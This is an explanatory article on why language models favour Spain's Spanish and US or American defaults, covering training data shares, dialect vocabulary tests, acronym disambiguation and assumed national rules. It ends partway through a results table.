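# Why language models misread local cultures, and whether it can be fixed

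## How a language model comes to favour some cultures

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people in Lima, Lagos and Lyon use the same few. The answers suit some people better than others. A Chilean who wants help with a letter may get words used in Madrid rather than in Chile. A Peruvian who types the acronym of a public body may get an explanation of a foreign body with the same acronym. Someone who asks for advice about ageing parents may get an answer that assumes a view of duty and independence that nobody in the family holds.

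Researchers call this cultural bias or cultural misalignment. For Spanish, *El Sesgo Lingüístico Digital (SLD) en la inteligencia artificial* (2024) introduced a narrower term, "digital linguistic bias", for the hybrid language that AI systems produce, which mixes regional varieties of Spanish and shows the influence of English. Training happens in stages, and ordinary decisions about it can produce such results without any developer intending them.

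### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers collect a vast amount of text, mostly web pages, and have the model predict each next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave as an assistant. A base model reproduces the patterns in its training text, so its output depends heavily on what that text contains.

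Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives the web and acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. The imbalance carries over into collections built from the archive. FineWeb holds over 15 trillion tokens of English, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), while its companion FineWeb-2 holds a little over 3 trillion words for all other languages together. The text left after filtering is skewed too. The makers of C4, an earlier collection, removed pages using lists of banned websites and offensive words, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the remaining English as heavy with Wikipedia articles, patents and American news. Developers also choose how much of each language to use, so they can counter the imbalance. The team behind the Salamandra models,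 for instance, doubled the share of Iberian languages, according to *XDoGE* (2025).

Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. People, or other models, write example questions with good answers, and the developer trains the model to answer in the same way. An example about planning a wedding reflects the kind of wedding its writer has in mind. In preference training, raters then compare answers to the same question, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Both stages are part of post-training, which means all training after pretraining. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, argue that the ratings reflect the raters' cultural backgrounds. If most raters are WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), the training rewards one set of cultural assumptions. They take this point from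 earlier literature and did not measure it themselves.

A model's default is what it assumes about country, dialect or values when the user does not say. For English, researchers have measured defaults at every stage of training. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British spellings and words and looked for them in public training data. Six pretraining collections were between 72% and 80% American on a broader measure that also includes grammar and phrasing. Across 21 post-training datasets, 76% of the matched forms were American, rising to 81% in the preference and safety data. In all five model families where they could compare a base model with its post-trained version, British forms were at a greater disadvantage after post-training, though the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Spelling shows roughly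 where a text came from but not what the raters valued, and public datasets may differ from companies' private ones.

### How much Spanish and Portuguese the models get

Latam-GPT is a language model that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, is building with some 60 institutions in 15 countries. Its promoters say that Spanish makes up about 4% of the data used to train large AI models and Portuguese about 2%. TeleSemana (2026), a telecommunications news site, repeats these figures without giving a source or explaining how they were calculated.

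Nobody outside the companies can check in detail what the leading models were trained on. Most developers keep the detailed composition of their data private, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, and only a few projects publish the data itself. European law now obliges providers to publish a summary. Under the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), they list the languages the data covers but need not give each language's share, and they give national or regional detail only where they have it readily available. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes the languages as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage" and gives no figure for any of them. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists Claude Opus 4.6 and several of Google's Gemini models among those whose mandatory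 summaries the lab could not find.

Older disclosures allow a rough test of the promoters' figures. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) puts the training mix for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, at 89.7% English and about 2% for all other human languages together, so Spanish alone cannot have made up 4%. Languages other than English made up 8% of Llama 3's mix. At the promoters' figures, Spanish and Portuguese would have taken three quarters of that, which seems high. Counts of the web give higher shares than the promoters do. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put Spanish at 6.0% of websites in August 2026 and English at 49.5%. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, counts pages instead of sites and arrives at 7.7% for Spanish, 3.2% for Portuguese and only 20.1% for English. The promoters' figures fall between the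 old training mixes and the web counts, and are probably of the right order of magnitude but not reliable beyond that.

A share for "Spanish" also doesn't show which countries the text comes from. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) cites a figure of more than 520 million first-language Spanish speakers. Fewer than a tenth of them live in Spain. Yet in its March 2025 crawl, Common Crawl found 0.88% of web addresses under Spain's domain, .es, compared with 0.33% for Argentina, 0.30% for Mexico, 0.24% for Chile and 0.08% for Peru. Portuguese shows the opposite pattern, with 1.59% for Brazil and 0.31% for Portugal. Domains are only a rough guide to origin, since over 40% of all the addresses end in .com and could belong to anyone.

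A page's language can also indicate where it comes from. de la Torre Veguillas, Gerdt and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties*, trained a classifier to tell Spain's Spanish from Latin America's and applied it to the 250.9 million Spanish documents in a web collection called MADLAD-400. Strict rules, which combined the classifier's score with web addresses and characteristic words, identified 71.1 million documents as Spain's and 61.9 million as Latin American, leaving some 118 million unplaced. The Latin American rule also excluded texts with *voseo*, the use of *vos* for "you" that is normal in Argentina, so the two totals don't cover all the documents from each region. Even so, they are hard to explain unless Spain is overrepresented relative to its population.

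### How a plurality becomes a rule

A request in Spanish often carries no hint of where the user lives. The model still has to produce one word for "car", and Spanish has several. In the dialect database that Kawasaki used, people in Spain mainly say *coche*, while Argentines use *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* side by side. Many other Latin American countries prefer *carro*. An elementary law of probability describes how these habits combine:

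P(word | prompt) = Σ P(country | prompt) × P(word | country, prompt)

The sum (Σ) runs over all the countries the text might come from. Each term is the probability that the model gives to a country, given the prompt, multiplied by the probability of the word in text from that country. The formula describes the text that the model imitates. A model that predicts such text well will behave as if it had done the sum, even if nothing in it corresponds to a list of countries and their probabilities.

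In a simplified, invented example, 40% of the Spanish text about cars that gives no sign of its origin comes from places where people write only *coche*, 35% from places where they write only *carro*, and 25% from places where they write only *auto*. The probability of *coche* is then 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.35 for *carro* and 0.25 for *auto*.

The word the user sees depends on how the software picks from these probabilities. If it draws at random in proportion to them, *coche* turns up 40% of the time. If it always takes the most likely word, *coche* turns up every time, although 60% of the text used something else. The software can also choose in a way that falls between these two, using a number called the temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5,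 *coche* rises from 40% to 46%. At 0.2, it reaches 62%, while *auto* falls from 25% to 6%.

In the extreme case, a model would always give the majority culture's answer, but real models may stay well short of that. Nayeem and Rafiei put questions in neutral English to ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between 66% and 79% of the answers were American. That is close to the American share of the pretraining collections. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the first counts whole answers, but they give no sign that a majority in the training data grows to 100% of the answers.

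A cultural cue is any hint of the user's place or culture, and it changes the weights on the countries. Suppose the sentence already contains *celular*, the usual Latin American word for a mobile phone, and that writers use this word 5% of the time in places that say *coche* and 95% of the time elsewhere. Multiplying the old weights by these rates and rescaling them to total 100% cuts the weight of the *coche* places from 40% to about 3%. *Carro* rises to 56% and becomes the most likely word.

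Real models don't make this correction reliably. A translation model trained on the MADLAD-400 collection produced *Dejé mi teléfono celular en el coche* ("I left my mobile phone in the car"), which de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues give as an example of mixed varieties of Spanish. According to Kawasaki's database, *coche* is also common in Buenos Aires, so the sentence would pass there and the mixture is milder than it looks. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues' tests of the same model are stronger evidence. It used Spain's everyday vocabulary in 62% of the sentences that called for it, but *vosotros*, Spain's informal plural "you", in only 10%. A model can therefore lean towards Spain in some features of the language and away from it in others.

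### Countries as a stand-in for cultures

The formula adds up countries because most of the evidence is sorted by country. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) notes that the field has defined "culture" broadly and often inconsistently. Researchers usually mean some set of facts, customs, values and ways of speaking that a group shares, and they study it through a proxy. Of the papers that *CultureMINE* (2026) surveyed, 72.8% used language as the proxy and 22.2% used a country or region. Language is a poor proxy for Latin America, where a question in Spanish could come from Tijuana or Tierra del Fuego.

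Countries are better stand-ins for cultures, and they are convenient. The World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs that is often used to compare models with people, samples by country, and dialect databases and web domains are also divided that way. But a Quechua-speaking farmer near Puno and a bank clerk in Lima both count as "Peru", and the farmer may have more in common with a neighbour across the Bolivian border than with the clerk. A national average can misrepresent both of them. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) does not reject such stand-ins for this reason, but suggests treating them as "partial windows". That seems right, because a model that answers well for the average Peruvian has passed a useful test but may still answer badly for many Peruvians.

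### Four causes of a wrong answer

Suppose a user in Bogotá asks a language model for a text about cars, and it uses *coche* where a Colombian would write *carro*. This mistake can have different causes, which need different fixes.

The model may lack the knowledge. In the formula, the probability of the word given Colombia is then wrong, so the error persists even when the user names the country and asks what people there call a car. Such gaps exist. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini scored 88.0% on questions in Spanish about Spain and 81.5% on questions in Spanish about Spanish-speaking Latin America, though one set of questions may have been harder than the other. The natural remedy is to train the model on more text from the region.

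A language model sometimes has local knowledge that it does not use. It answers *carro* when asked directly for the Colombian word for "car", but writes *coche* in an advertisement for a garage in Bogotá. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that local knowledge survives training and that the right intervention can bring it out. If so, collecting more Colombian text would do little to improve the advertisement, but a better prompt or different post-training might help a lot.

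A model can guess the wrong context only when the request leaves the place open. The user in Bogotá never mentioned Colombia, so the model assumed the place that its training text made most likely. Such a request is an underspecified prompt, meaning that the right answer depends on a country the prompt does not name. *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how well models understand emotional reactions in different countries, found that accuracy fell significantly when only the language of the question hinted at the country. The user can solve this problem by naming the country, or the model can ask. Knowledge alone will not help, because without a cue any single word for "car" will be wrong for some users.

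It is harder to use vocabulary to show that a model's values differ from the user's. A model may place the user in Colombia, have an accurate picture of Colombian family life and still advise her to put her career before her parents' wishes. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a survey of cultural values, and most of the models leaned towards the United States when the prompt specified no culture. Missing facts do not explain the advice to the user in Colombia, and a national average cannot correct it, since plenty of Colombians would tell her the same. Somebody has to decide whether the answer should follow her own values or those of most people around her.

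## Why models know the Spanish of Spain best

Spanish text often shows where its writer comes from. The plainest sign is vocabulary, such as *coche*, *carro* or *auto* for a car. The words for "you" also vary by region. People in Madrid address a group of friends as *vosotros*, while Latin Americans say *ustedes*, which most Spaniards keep for formal occasions. A single friend is *tú* in Madrid, Lima and Mexico City but *vos* in Buenos Aires, and the verb changes with the pronoun. *Transforming Tuberculosis Care* (2025), a paper on language models for communication between clinicians and patients, gives *vos tenés* for *tú tienes* ("you have") and *hacelo* for *hazlo* ("do it") as Argentine examples. An Argentine easily understands *hazlo*, but it sounds foreign in a local advertisement or a message to a neighbour.

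Digital linguistic bias includes the influence of English on a model's Spanish. It also includes a preference for some varieties of Spanish over others, as *Es igual pero no es lo mismo* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025) explains. Two studies have examined this preference by asking models what people in a given place say. Their results show which varieties a model knows, but not which one it writes in when nobody names a country. People who complain that chatbots "speak Peninsular Spanish", the Spanish of Spain, are usually talking about this default.

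### A dialect survey with models as informants

Dialectologists learn who uses which words by asking people, and Kawasaki asked ten language models similar questions. The correct answers came from VARILEX, a database in which local linguists have marked the predominant words for 934 concepts in 21 Spanish-speaking countries, counting Puerto Rico as a country. It holds 9,057 words; the median concept has eight, and one has 114.

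Every question began by giving the model a nationality, as in "You are from Chile, aren't you?" The yes-no questions then asked whether it usually used a certain word for a certain thing. Each country had 242 words that are predominant there and 242 that are rare or absent, for a total of 10,164 yes-no questions across all countries. The 16,637 multiple-choice questions each gave a numbered list of words for one concept, and the model had to pick all those it would usually use. Each concept had between two and twenty words.

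Three of the models are commercial: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and GPT-4o. The other seven have downloadable weights and range from Qwen2.5 7B to Gemma 4 31B. Haiku and Flash Lite are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so we can't tell from these results how the leading models of December 2026 would do.

### Scoring a list of words

A multiple-choice answer can be partly right, because many countries have several common words for the same thing. Kawasaki therefore measured the overlap between the model's list and the correct list with the Jaccard coefficient, J, the number of words that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one.

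VARILEX has six words for "car": *auto*, *automóvil*, *carro*, *coche*, *concho* and *máquina*. In Spain only *coche* is predominant, while in Argentina *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* all are. If a model picks only *coche* for both countries, its list is identical to Spain's, so J is 1, but it shares only one word out of three with Argentina's, so J is 1/3.

Some overlap would arise by luck, and more of it when the lists are long. The adjusted score subtracts the overlap to be expected from random picks, E[J], and rescales the rest so that a perfect answer still gets 1:

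J_adj = (J − E[J]) / (1 − E[J]), where E[J] ≈ st / (N(s + t) − st)

Here N is the number of words offered, s the number of correct words and t the number the model picked. For Argentina, N is 6, s is 3 and t is 1, so E[J] is 3 / (24 − 3), or 1/7. The adjusted score is (1/3 − 1/7) / (1 − 1/7), or about 0.22. Spain's adjusted score stays at 1. A model that picked all six words for Argentina would get an unadjusted score of 0.5 but an adjusted score of zero. Negative scores count as zero.

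The adjustment corrects for luck, but correct but incomplete answers still lose marks. A model that answers *coche* for Buenos Aires is correct but scores 0.22, because a full score requires all of the country's usual words. A model that tends to name a single word will therefore do better on countries where one word dominates, even if it knows other countries' words equally well.

### Spain at the top, Chile at the bottom

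Nine of the ten models scored highest on Spain in the multiple-choice format, and eight did in the yes-no format. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception in both formats, scoring highest on Equatorial Guinea and Peru, and Qwen2.5 7B did best on Mexico in the yes-no format. Even on Spain, no model scored above 0.503 in the multiple-choice format, so the models do not know Peninsular Spanish well.

The table below gives averages over the ten models for eight of the countries, calculated from Kawasaki's results. The last two columns show the measures Kawasaki used to explain the differences. Web text is the amount of text from each country in CEREAL, a collection of Spanish-language web documents labeled by country. Distance is how little a country's usual words overlap with Spain's, from 0 (the same words) to 1 (none in common).

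| Country | Multiple choice | Yes-no | Web text (billion tokens) | Distance from Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.380 | 0.609 | 48.8 | 0 |
| Argentina | 0.329 | 0.493 | 12.8 | 0.579 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 0.295 | 0.326 | 0.02 | 0.554 |
| Mexico | 0.288 | 0.510 | 10.8 | 0.600 |
| Costa Rica | 0.271 | 0.416 | 0.4 | 0.792 |
| Colombia | 0.245 | 0.534 | 4.9 | 0.851 |
| Cuba | 0.237 | 0.371 | 1.1 | 0.545 |
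| Chile | 0.138 | 0.352 | 6.6 | 0.773 |

The yes-no column shows the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that were right) with recall (the share of the predominant words that got a yes). Because half the correct answers were yes, a model that always answered yes would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite (0.696) and GPT-4o (0.687) beat that. Ministral 3 8B came close at 0.658, largely by answering yes to most questions.

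By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5's precision and recall imply that it said yes fewer than a hundred times in more than 10,000 questions. It scored zero for 15 countries, but its multiple-choice average was 0.259, against 0.137 for a simple rule that picks the first few options, so it must know more than its zero scores indicate. Perhaps a model trained not to pose as a person answers no when a question treats it as a Cuban.

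These habits help explain why Equatorial Guinea comes last when models judge one word at a time but third when they choose from a list. Kawasaki points to the country's tiny amount of web text, which gives a model little evidence for judging a word by itself. In a list, a model that picks Spain's word will often be right, because Equatorial Guinea shares many words with Spain. Kawasaki acknowledges that a model could do this without knowing anything about Equatorial Guinea. The last place is also largely due to models that hardly ever said yes. Three of the ten scored zero for the country, while GPT-4o scored 0.722, its seventh-best result out of 21.

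### More text, or more words in common with Spain

If models do best on Spain's words because they were trained on more text from Spain, the amount of text should also predict their scores for other countries. Kawasaki tested this by using regressions to estimate how strongly each country's score is associated with its amount of web text and with its distance from Spain. The amount of text generally had the stronger association in the yes-no format, while distance did in the multiple-choice format. An earlier Japanese paper by Kawasaki, *大規模言語モデルにおけるスペイン語の方言バイアス* ("Dialect bias in Spanish in large language models"), also used multiple-choice questions and found no significant correlation between a model's scores and the estimated amount of training data for each variety.

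Models have plausibly learned Spain's vocabulary and apply it too widely, which would explain why they do well on countries that share it and badly on those that don't. But 21 countries are too few to cleanly separate the effect of vocabulary from that of the amount of text, especially since Spain has by far the most text and, by definition, a vocabulary distance of zero. Cuba is also an exception, since its vocabulary is the closest to Spain's but it ranked third from last in the multiple-choice format.

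Chile is harder still to explain. It has the fourth-largest amount of web text, and models scored almost twice as high on Costa Rica and Colombia, which are both further from Spain. Kawasaki suggests that distinctively Chilean words may be more common in speech than on the web. That may be true, but the best model scored only 0.027 higher than the worst on Chile (0.152 against 0.125), while the gap in every other country was more than 0.1. If Chilean words were merely obscure, the stronger models should still know more of them than the weaker ones.

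Faulty labels would produce that pattern. For example, if the linguists had marked nearly every word on the lists as usual in Chile, a model that picked only the most common ones would score close to zero, even if it had learned Chilean Spanish well. Kawasaki names labeling errors as a possible cause of differences between countries but doesn't single out Chile. Until somebody checks the labels, the Chilean result is weak evidence about the models.

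### An earlier test that included grammar

Mayor-Rocher and colleagues had already run a smaller test, which gives an independent check. They tested nine models available in early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven small open models with 3 to 11 billion parameters. They used only 30 questions, but 20 were about grammar, which Kawasaki left out. They put the questions to each model seven times, each time telling it to answer as a native of a different region. In one question, the models had to choose whether *vístete y corre* or *vístete y córrele* sounded more natural for "you're late, get dressed and run". The correct answer is *vístete y córrele* for Mexico and Central America and *vístete y corre* everywhere else.

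All nine models did best on Peninsular Spanish. GPT-4o got 29 of the 30 questions right for Spain and 28 for Rioplatense Spanish, the variety of Argentina and Uruguay. It got 24 for Chile, 22 for the Caribbean mainland, and 21 each for the Andes, the Caribbean islands and the region of Mexico and Central America. The seven open models got between 17 and 25 for Spain, and between 10 and 20 for each of the other varieties.

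Most models recognised *voseo* but missed less well-known features, such as the Caribbean word order in *¿Cómo tú te llamas?* ("What's your name?"), which puts the pronoun before the verb. They also chose *frijoles* or *alubias* for beans where people on the Caribbean coast of South America say *caraotas*. Even their Peninsular Spanish was bookish. Eight of the nine chose the grammatically correct *esta agua* ("this water"), but the test expected *este agua*, which Mayor-Rocher and colleagues describe as the common form in Spain.

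Both studies tested GPT-4o, and both ranked Spain first and Argentina near the top, but their results for Chile differ. In the 30-question test, GPT-4o missed only one of the ten vocabulary questions for Chile, a better result than for Mexico or the Andes, which adds to the doubts about the Chilean labels in VARILEX. The small open models missed between six and eight of the ten, so they do seem to have a real gap in Chilean vocabulary.

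Mayor-Rocher and colleagues also compared the average score for each variety with the number of words from those countries in CEREAL, and found a correlation of 0.94. This suggests that more text brings more knowledge, but the correlation rests on only seven points, and Spain strongly influences it because its collection is more than three times as large as any other region's. GPT-4o's results outside Spain fit the pattern less well. Mexico and Central America together have nearly as much text in CEREAL as Argentina and Uruguay, but GPT-4o got seven fewer questions right for them.

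With so few questions, a couple of badly chosen ones could change the order of the lower-ranked regions, and the researchers recommend further tests. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) is a broader resource that combines test sets for varieties of Spanish and for other languages of Spain and Latin America into a ranking of models. The evidence is good for the narrower claim that the models in these two studies know Peninsular Spanish best, because Spain came out ahead in both studies even though they used different questions and scoring.

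### Which Spanish models write when nobody names a country

Tests of which Spanish models recognise best can't show which Spanish they write. A person can know British English best and still write American English at work. Kawasaki names text generation as the next thing to test.

In *Interacción humanx-chatbot*, Salerno and Vilar (2025), two linguists who speak the Spanish of Buenos Aires, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash for informal instructions for making a kite. They called it a *barrilete*, as Argentines do, but did not mention Argentina. GPT-4o suggested decorating it with *pegatinas* (stickers), a word typical of Spain. Gemini used *periódico* for newspaper, where an Argentine would say *diario*. *Periódico* is just as normal in Mexico as in Spain, so only *pegatinas* points to Spain in particular.

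When asked what *pegatinas* were, GPT-4o defined the word, offered other names and switched to *sticker* once the researchers had used it. Gemini answered the question about *periódico* as if a small child had asked it, mentioning a magic box. When the researchers replied that a *periódico* was a *diario*, Gemini took *diario* to mean a personal diary. It later described *periódico* as more general and formal and *diario* as more colloquial, although *diario* is the ordinary word in Argentina.

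In a second pair of conversations, Salerno and Vilar asked for instructions addressed to an Argentine. Both chatbots now used *vos* forms such as *podés* and *querés*, so they had been able to all along. But the adjustment was incomplete. GPT-4o opened with *aquí tienes*, a *tú* form, and ended with *salí a volar tu barrilete*, which sounds as if the reader were going to do the flying. The researchers suspect a literal translation of "fly your kite", which would put an English construction inside otherwise Argentine grammar.

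Salerno and Vilar think these choices reflect an ideology that treats one form of Spanish as the legitimate one. Their conversations can't establish that, because there were only four, the researchers deliberately played users who did not understand, and a model could produce the same words simply because they were common in its training text. The conversations do show that an Argentine word in the request was not enough to produce Argentine Spanish, but naming the reader's nationality produced most of it.

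The translation model that de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues tested usually chose Spain's vocabulary but seldom used *vosotros* to address a group, so its default was not simply Peninsular. The mixture of countries in the training text could explain this. Latin Americans use several different words for a car, for example, so Spain's word can be the most frequent. But they all use *ustedes*, and Spaniards also use it on formal occasions, so text from all these countries adds to its frequency. *Vos* is less common than *tú* across the Spanish-speaking world, which would lead a model to prefer *tú*.

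If this explanation is right, models should use Spain's word when Latin American countries differ, and the Latin American form when they agree. *Pegatinas* fits this prediction, because Latin Americans have several words for stickers. *Periódico*, which Spain shares with Mexico, fits too. The explanation is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require collecting thousands of answers to requests that name no country and counting each feature separately.

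### Neutral Spanish and the influence of a single source

A mixed default can also be deliberate. Tena-Arceo and Rodríguez-Inés (2026), in *Traducción automática y variación lingüística del español*, report that when Google Translate offers only one version of a language, its team combines the most widely used varieties because it considers no single variety the correct one. DeepL, a German competitor, added a separate option for Latin American Spanish in the third quarter of 2025. The choice of variety affects words such as "sweet potato", which is *boniato*, *camote* or *batata* depending on the place. Tena-Arceo and Rodríguez-Inés compared translations by ChatGPT, DeepL and Google Translate from April 2025 and concluded that offering only one kind of Spanish makes translations harder to understand and less effective for some readers.

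Companies often call such a compromise "neutral Spanish", but the press, the Royal Spanish Academy and film dubbing each have their own version. The dubbing version has a strong Mexican influence because Disney and other companies worked in Mexico to produce dialogue that every Spanish speaker would understand. The neutral Spanish a model produces may therefore depend on whether it was trained on newspapers or films.

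A Spanish-language cybersecurity assistant described in *VectraYX-Nano* (Santillana, 2026) may be an example. It has 42 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial chatbot, and uses *ustedes* by default. Santillana attributes this to the film and television subtitles in its training data and to the prevalence of Latin American dubbing. Subtitles made up 39 million of the 170 million pretraining tokens, but over 90% of the first phase, which trained the model on everyday conversation before any technical text.

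The observation comes from Santillana's own use of the model. A formal test with 100 prompts, some about *ustedes*, failed because the software looked for the questions under the wrong label, and all three models scored zero. Since *ustedes* is also the normal form for the great majority of Spanish speakers, many other collections of text might have had the same effect.

Another experiment with the same model shows how much the first source can shape its style. Santillana retrained it with general web pages in place of the subtitles and greeted both versions with *hola*. The subtitle version said hello and asked how it could help, after an odd question about the head of the team. The web version produced a rambling sentence about months and the year 2013. On a longer test of conversation, the subtitle version averaged 0.775 over four training runs and the web version 0.700, but they tied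 in two of the runs, so the difference is less certain than the two replies suggest. Nobody counted how often either version used *ustedes*. Santillana expects larger models to depend less on a single source.

De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues provide firmer evidence, because their model stopped using a pronoun when they changed its training data. They first trained it to translate from English into the Spanish of Spain using Spanish sentences paired with machine translations into English. This model translated English idioms too literally, so for a later version they replaced part of the data with about 310,000 pairs translated by people, a little over a quarter of the total. The later version handled idioms better but stopped using *vosotros* for an informal plural "you". Many of the new pairs came from Tatoeba, an online collection of example sentences, whose Spanish translations often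 use *ustedes*.

The team kept the human translations and filtered them for the next version. They removed Tatoeba pairs in which the English contained "you" but the Spanish gave no clear sign of *tú*, *vosotros* or *usted*. They also removed 18,964 pairs from their original data with the opposite fault, where the Spanish addressed the reader but the English had no "you". Spanish bloggers often address readers with phrases such as *os comentamos* ("we'll tell you"), and these pairs taught the model to put *vosotros* where it didn't belong.

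## When an acronym or a public rule means something else locally

Misreading an acronym changes the subject of a text, whereas an Argentine who reads *pegatinas* still knows that the text is about stickers. In Mexico, SAT stands for Servicio de Administración Tributaria, the federal tax authority, while in the United States it is an exam for university applicants. Costa Ricans know ICE as the state electricity company, the Instituto Costarricense de Electricidad, and Americans know it as Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In Chile, an AFP is a private company that manages workers' pension savings, but AFP also stands for Agence France-Presse and appears on news articles all over the world.

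Questions about public rules can be ambiguous in the same way as acronyms. The answer to "How much notice does my employer have to give me?" depends on the country, and the person asking may not realize they haven't named one.

### How context changes the odds

The words around an acronym change the odds of its meanings in the same way that *celular* changed the odds of *coche* and *carro*. The formula behind both calculations is Bayes' rule:

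P(tax | words) = P(tax) × P(words | tax) / [P(tax) × P(words | tax) + P(exam) × P(words | exam)]

In an invented example, 95% of the text that mentions SAT is about the exam and 5% is about Mexico's tax authority. A question mentions SAT and a *factura* (invoice), and the words around the acronym are 50 times as likely in text about the tax authority as in text about the exam. Multiplying each share by its relative likelihood gives 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for the tax authority and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for the exam. The probability that SAT means the tax authority rises from 5% to 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.95), or about 72%.

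The clue has to be strong because the starting odds are 19 to 1 against the Mexican reading. Words only ten times as likely under that reading as under the exam reading would raise the Mexican reading's probability to 34%, so the exam would still be more likely. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 84%. But words about tax tend to occur together, so the second one usually adds less.

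"What is the SAT?" contains no such clue, so the exam is the model's best guess. That guess is right 95% of the time if people ask about the two meanings in the same proportion as they write about them, but they may not. Agence France-Presse puts its initials on a vast number of articles, but few readers need to ask what they mean. Chileans have practical reasons to ask about their AFP, so a model that learned the odds from web text could favour the news agency too much.

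The language of the question also helps show which meaning is intended. If someone asks about the SAT in Spanish, a model is probably much more likely to interpret it as the tax authority than the exam. Spanish may help less when a Costa Rican asks about ICE, the state electricity company, because Spanish-language news also covers the American immigration agency.

### The few tests of acronyms

Complaints that language models misread Latin American acronyms are easier to find than tests of whether they do. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) mentions users who report models "misreading local acronyms", but names no acronym and cites no test. *Una inteligencia artificial que hable nuestro idioma* (2025), an opinion piece in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, makes the same complaint about the changing acronyms of local bureaucracy. The two pieces may not be independent,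 since both quote the same ChatGPT description of Latin American culture.

Santillana prepared a direct test by including questions on acronyms among the 100 prompts for the Spanish cybersecurity assistant, but the file error that spoiled the questions about *ustedes* spoiled these too. The only evidence left is Santillana's informal impression from using the assistant. It correctly interpreted references such as *alerta del CSIRT-CL*, an alert from Chile's computer security response team, more often than did Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger general model. That example is easy because CSIRT-CL ends in Chile's country code. Two of the acronyms that Santillana lists as Latin American, CCN-CERT and INCIBE, belong to public bodies in Spain.

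The closest real data come from medical Catalan. Kotatkova (2025), in *Desxifrar sigles mèdiques en català amb ChatGPT, Gemini i Copilot*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Microsoft's Copilot on 60 acronyms, most of them two letters long. Each acronym had at least five medical meanings and three non-medical ones. Kotatkova opened a new chat for each question and presented every acronym in four ways: alone, as something in the user's medical report, in a real sentence and in a short paragraph.

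When the acronym stood alone, the chatbots found the intended meaning for 3% to 10% of the set. They usually offered a list of meanings, and Kotatkova accepted the answer if the intended one was anywhere on it. Mentioning a medical report raised the scores only to 12% to 18%. A sentence of context raised them to 67% to 93%, and a paragraph to 80% to 97%, even though the chatbots now nearly always gave a single meaning.

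The chatbots therefore knew most of these meanings and lacked only the context. The medical report helped so little because it ruled out the non-medical meanings but still left five or more medical ones. Under Bayes' rule, a clue that fits all the remaining meanings equally well doesn't change their relative probabilities.

One of the 60 acronyms, CAP, names a local institution, the *centre d'atenció primària*, a public health centre in Catalonia. All three chatbots included this meaning in their answers even without context. The question was in Catalan, which points to a fairly small area.

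Some errors remained even with the added context. In a sentence about a biopsy and a removed tumour, CID meant *carcinoma intraductal*, but Copilot read it as the International Classification of Diseases, whose name has those initials in Portuguese but not in Catalan. All three chatbots failed to recognise AT as Takayasu arteritis, even in a full paragraph. Missing knowledge may also be more common outside English. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 did well on English acronyms but much worse on German and Portuguese ones.

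### Whose rules a model assumes

A business magazine reported that during the 2026 tax season, accountants in Canada had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite this report and measure how often models make such assumptions. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, and prepared each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese.

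Four of the seven models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). None is among the strongest models of December 2026. Each prompt ran under three conditions with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. One condition had no system prompt, one asked for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and one required a single best answer. This produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator recorded whose rules each response described, without seeing which model had written it.

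The table below shows averages over the seven models, calculated from Wang and Suresh's results.

| System prompt | Language | US rules | China's rules | Another country's rules | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| None | Chinese | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 36% |
| Helpful | English | 25% | 1% | 1% | 28% | 45% |
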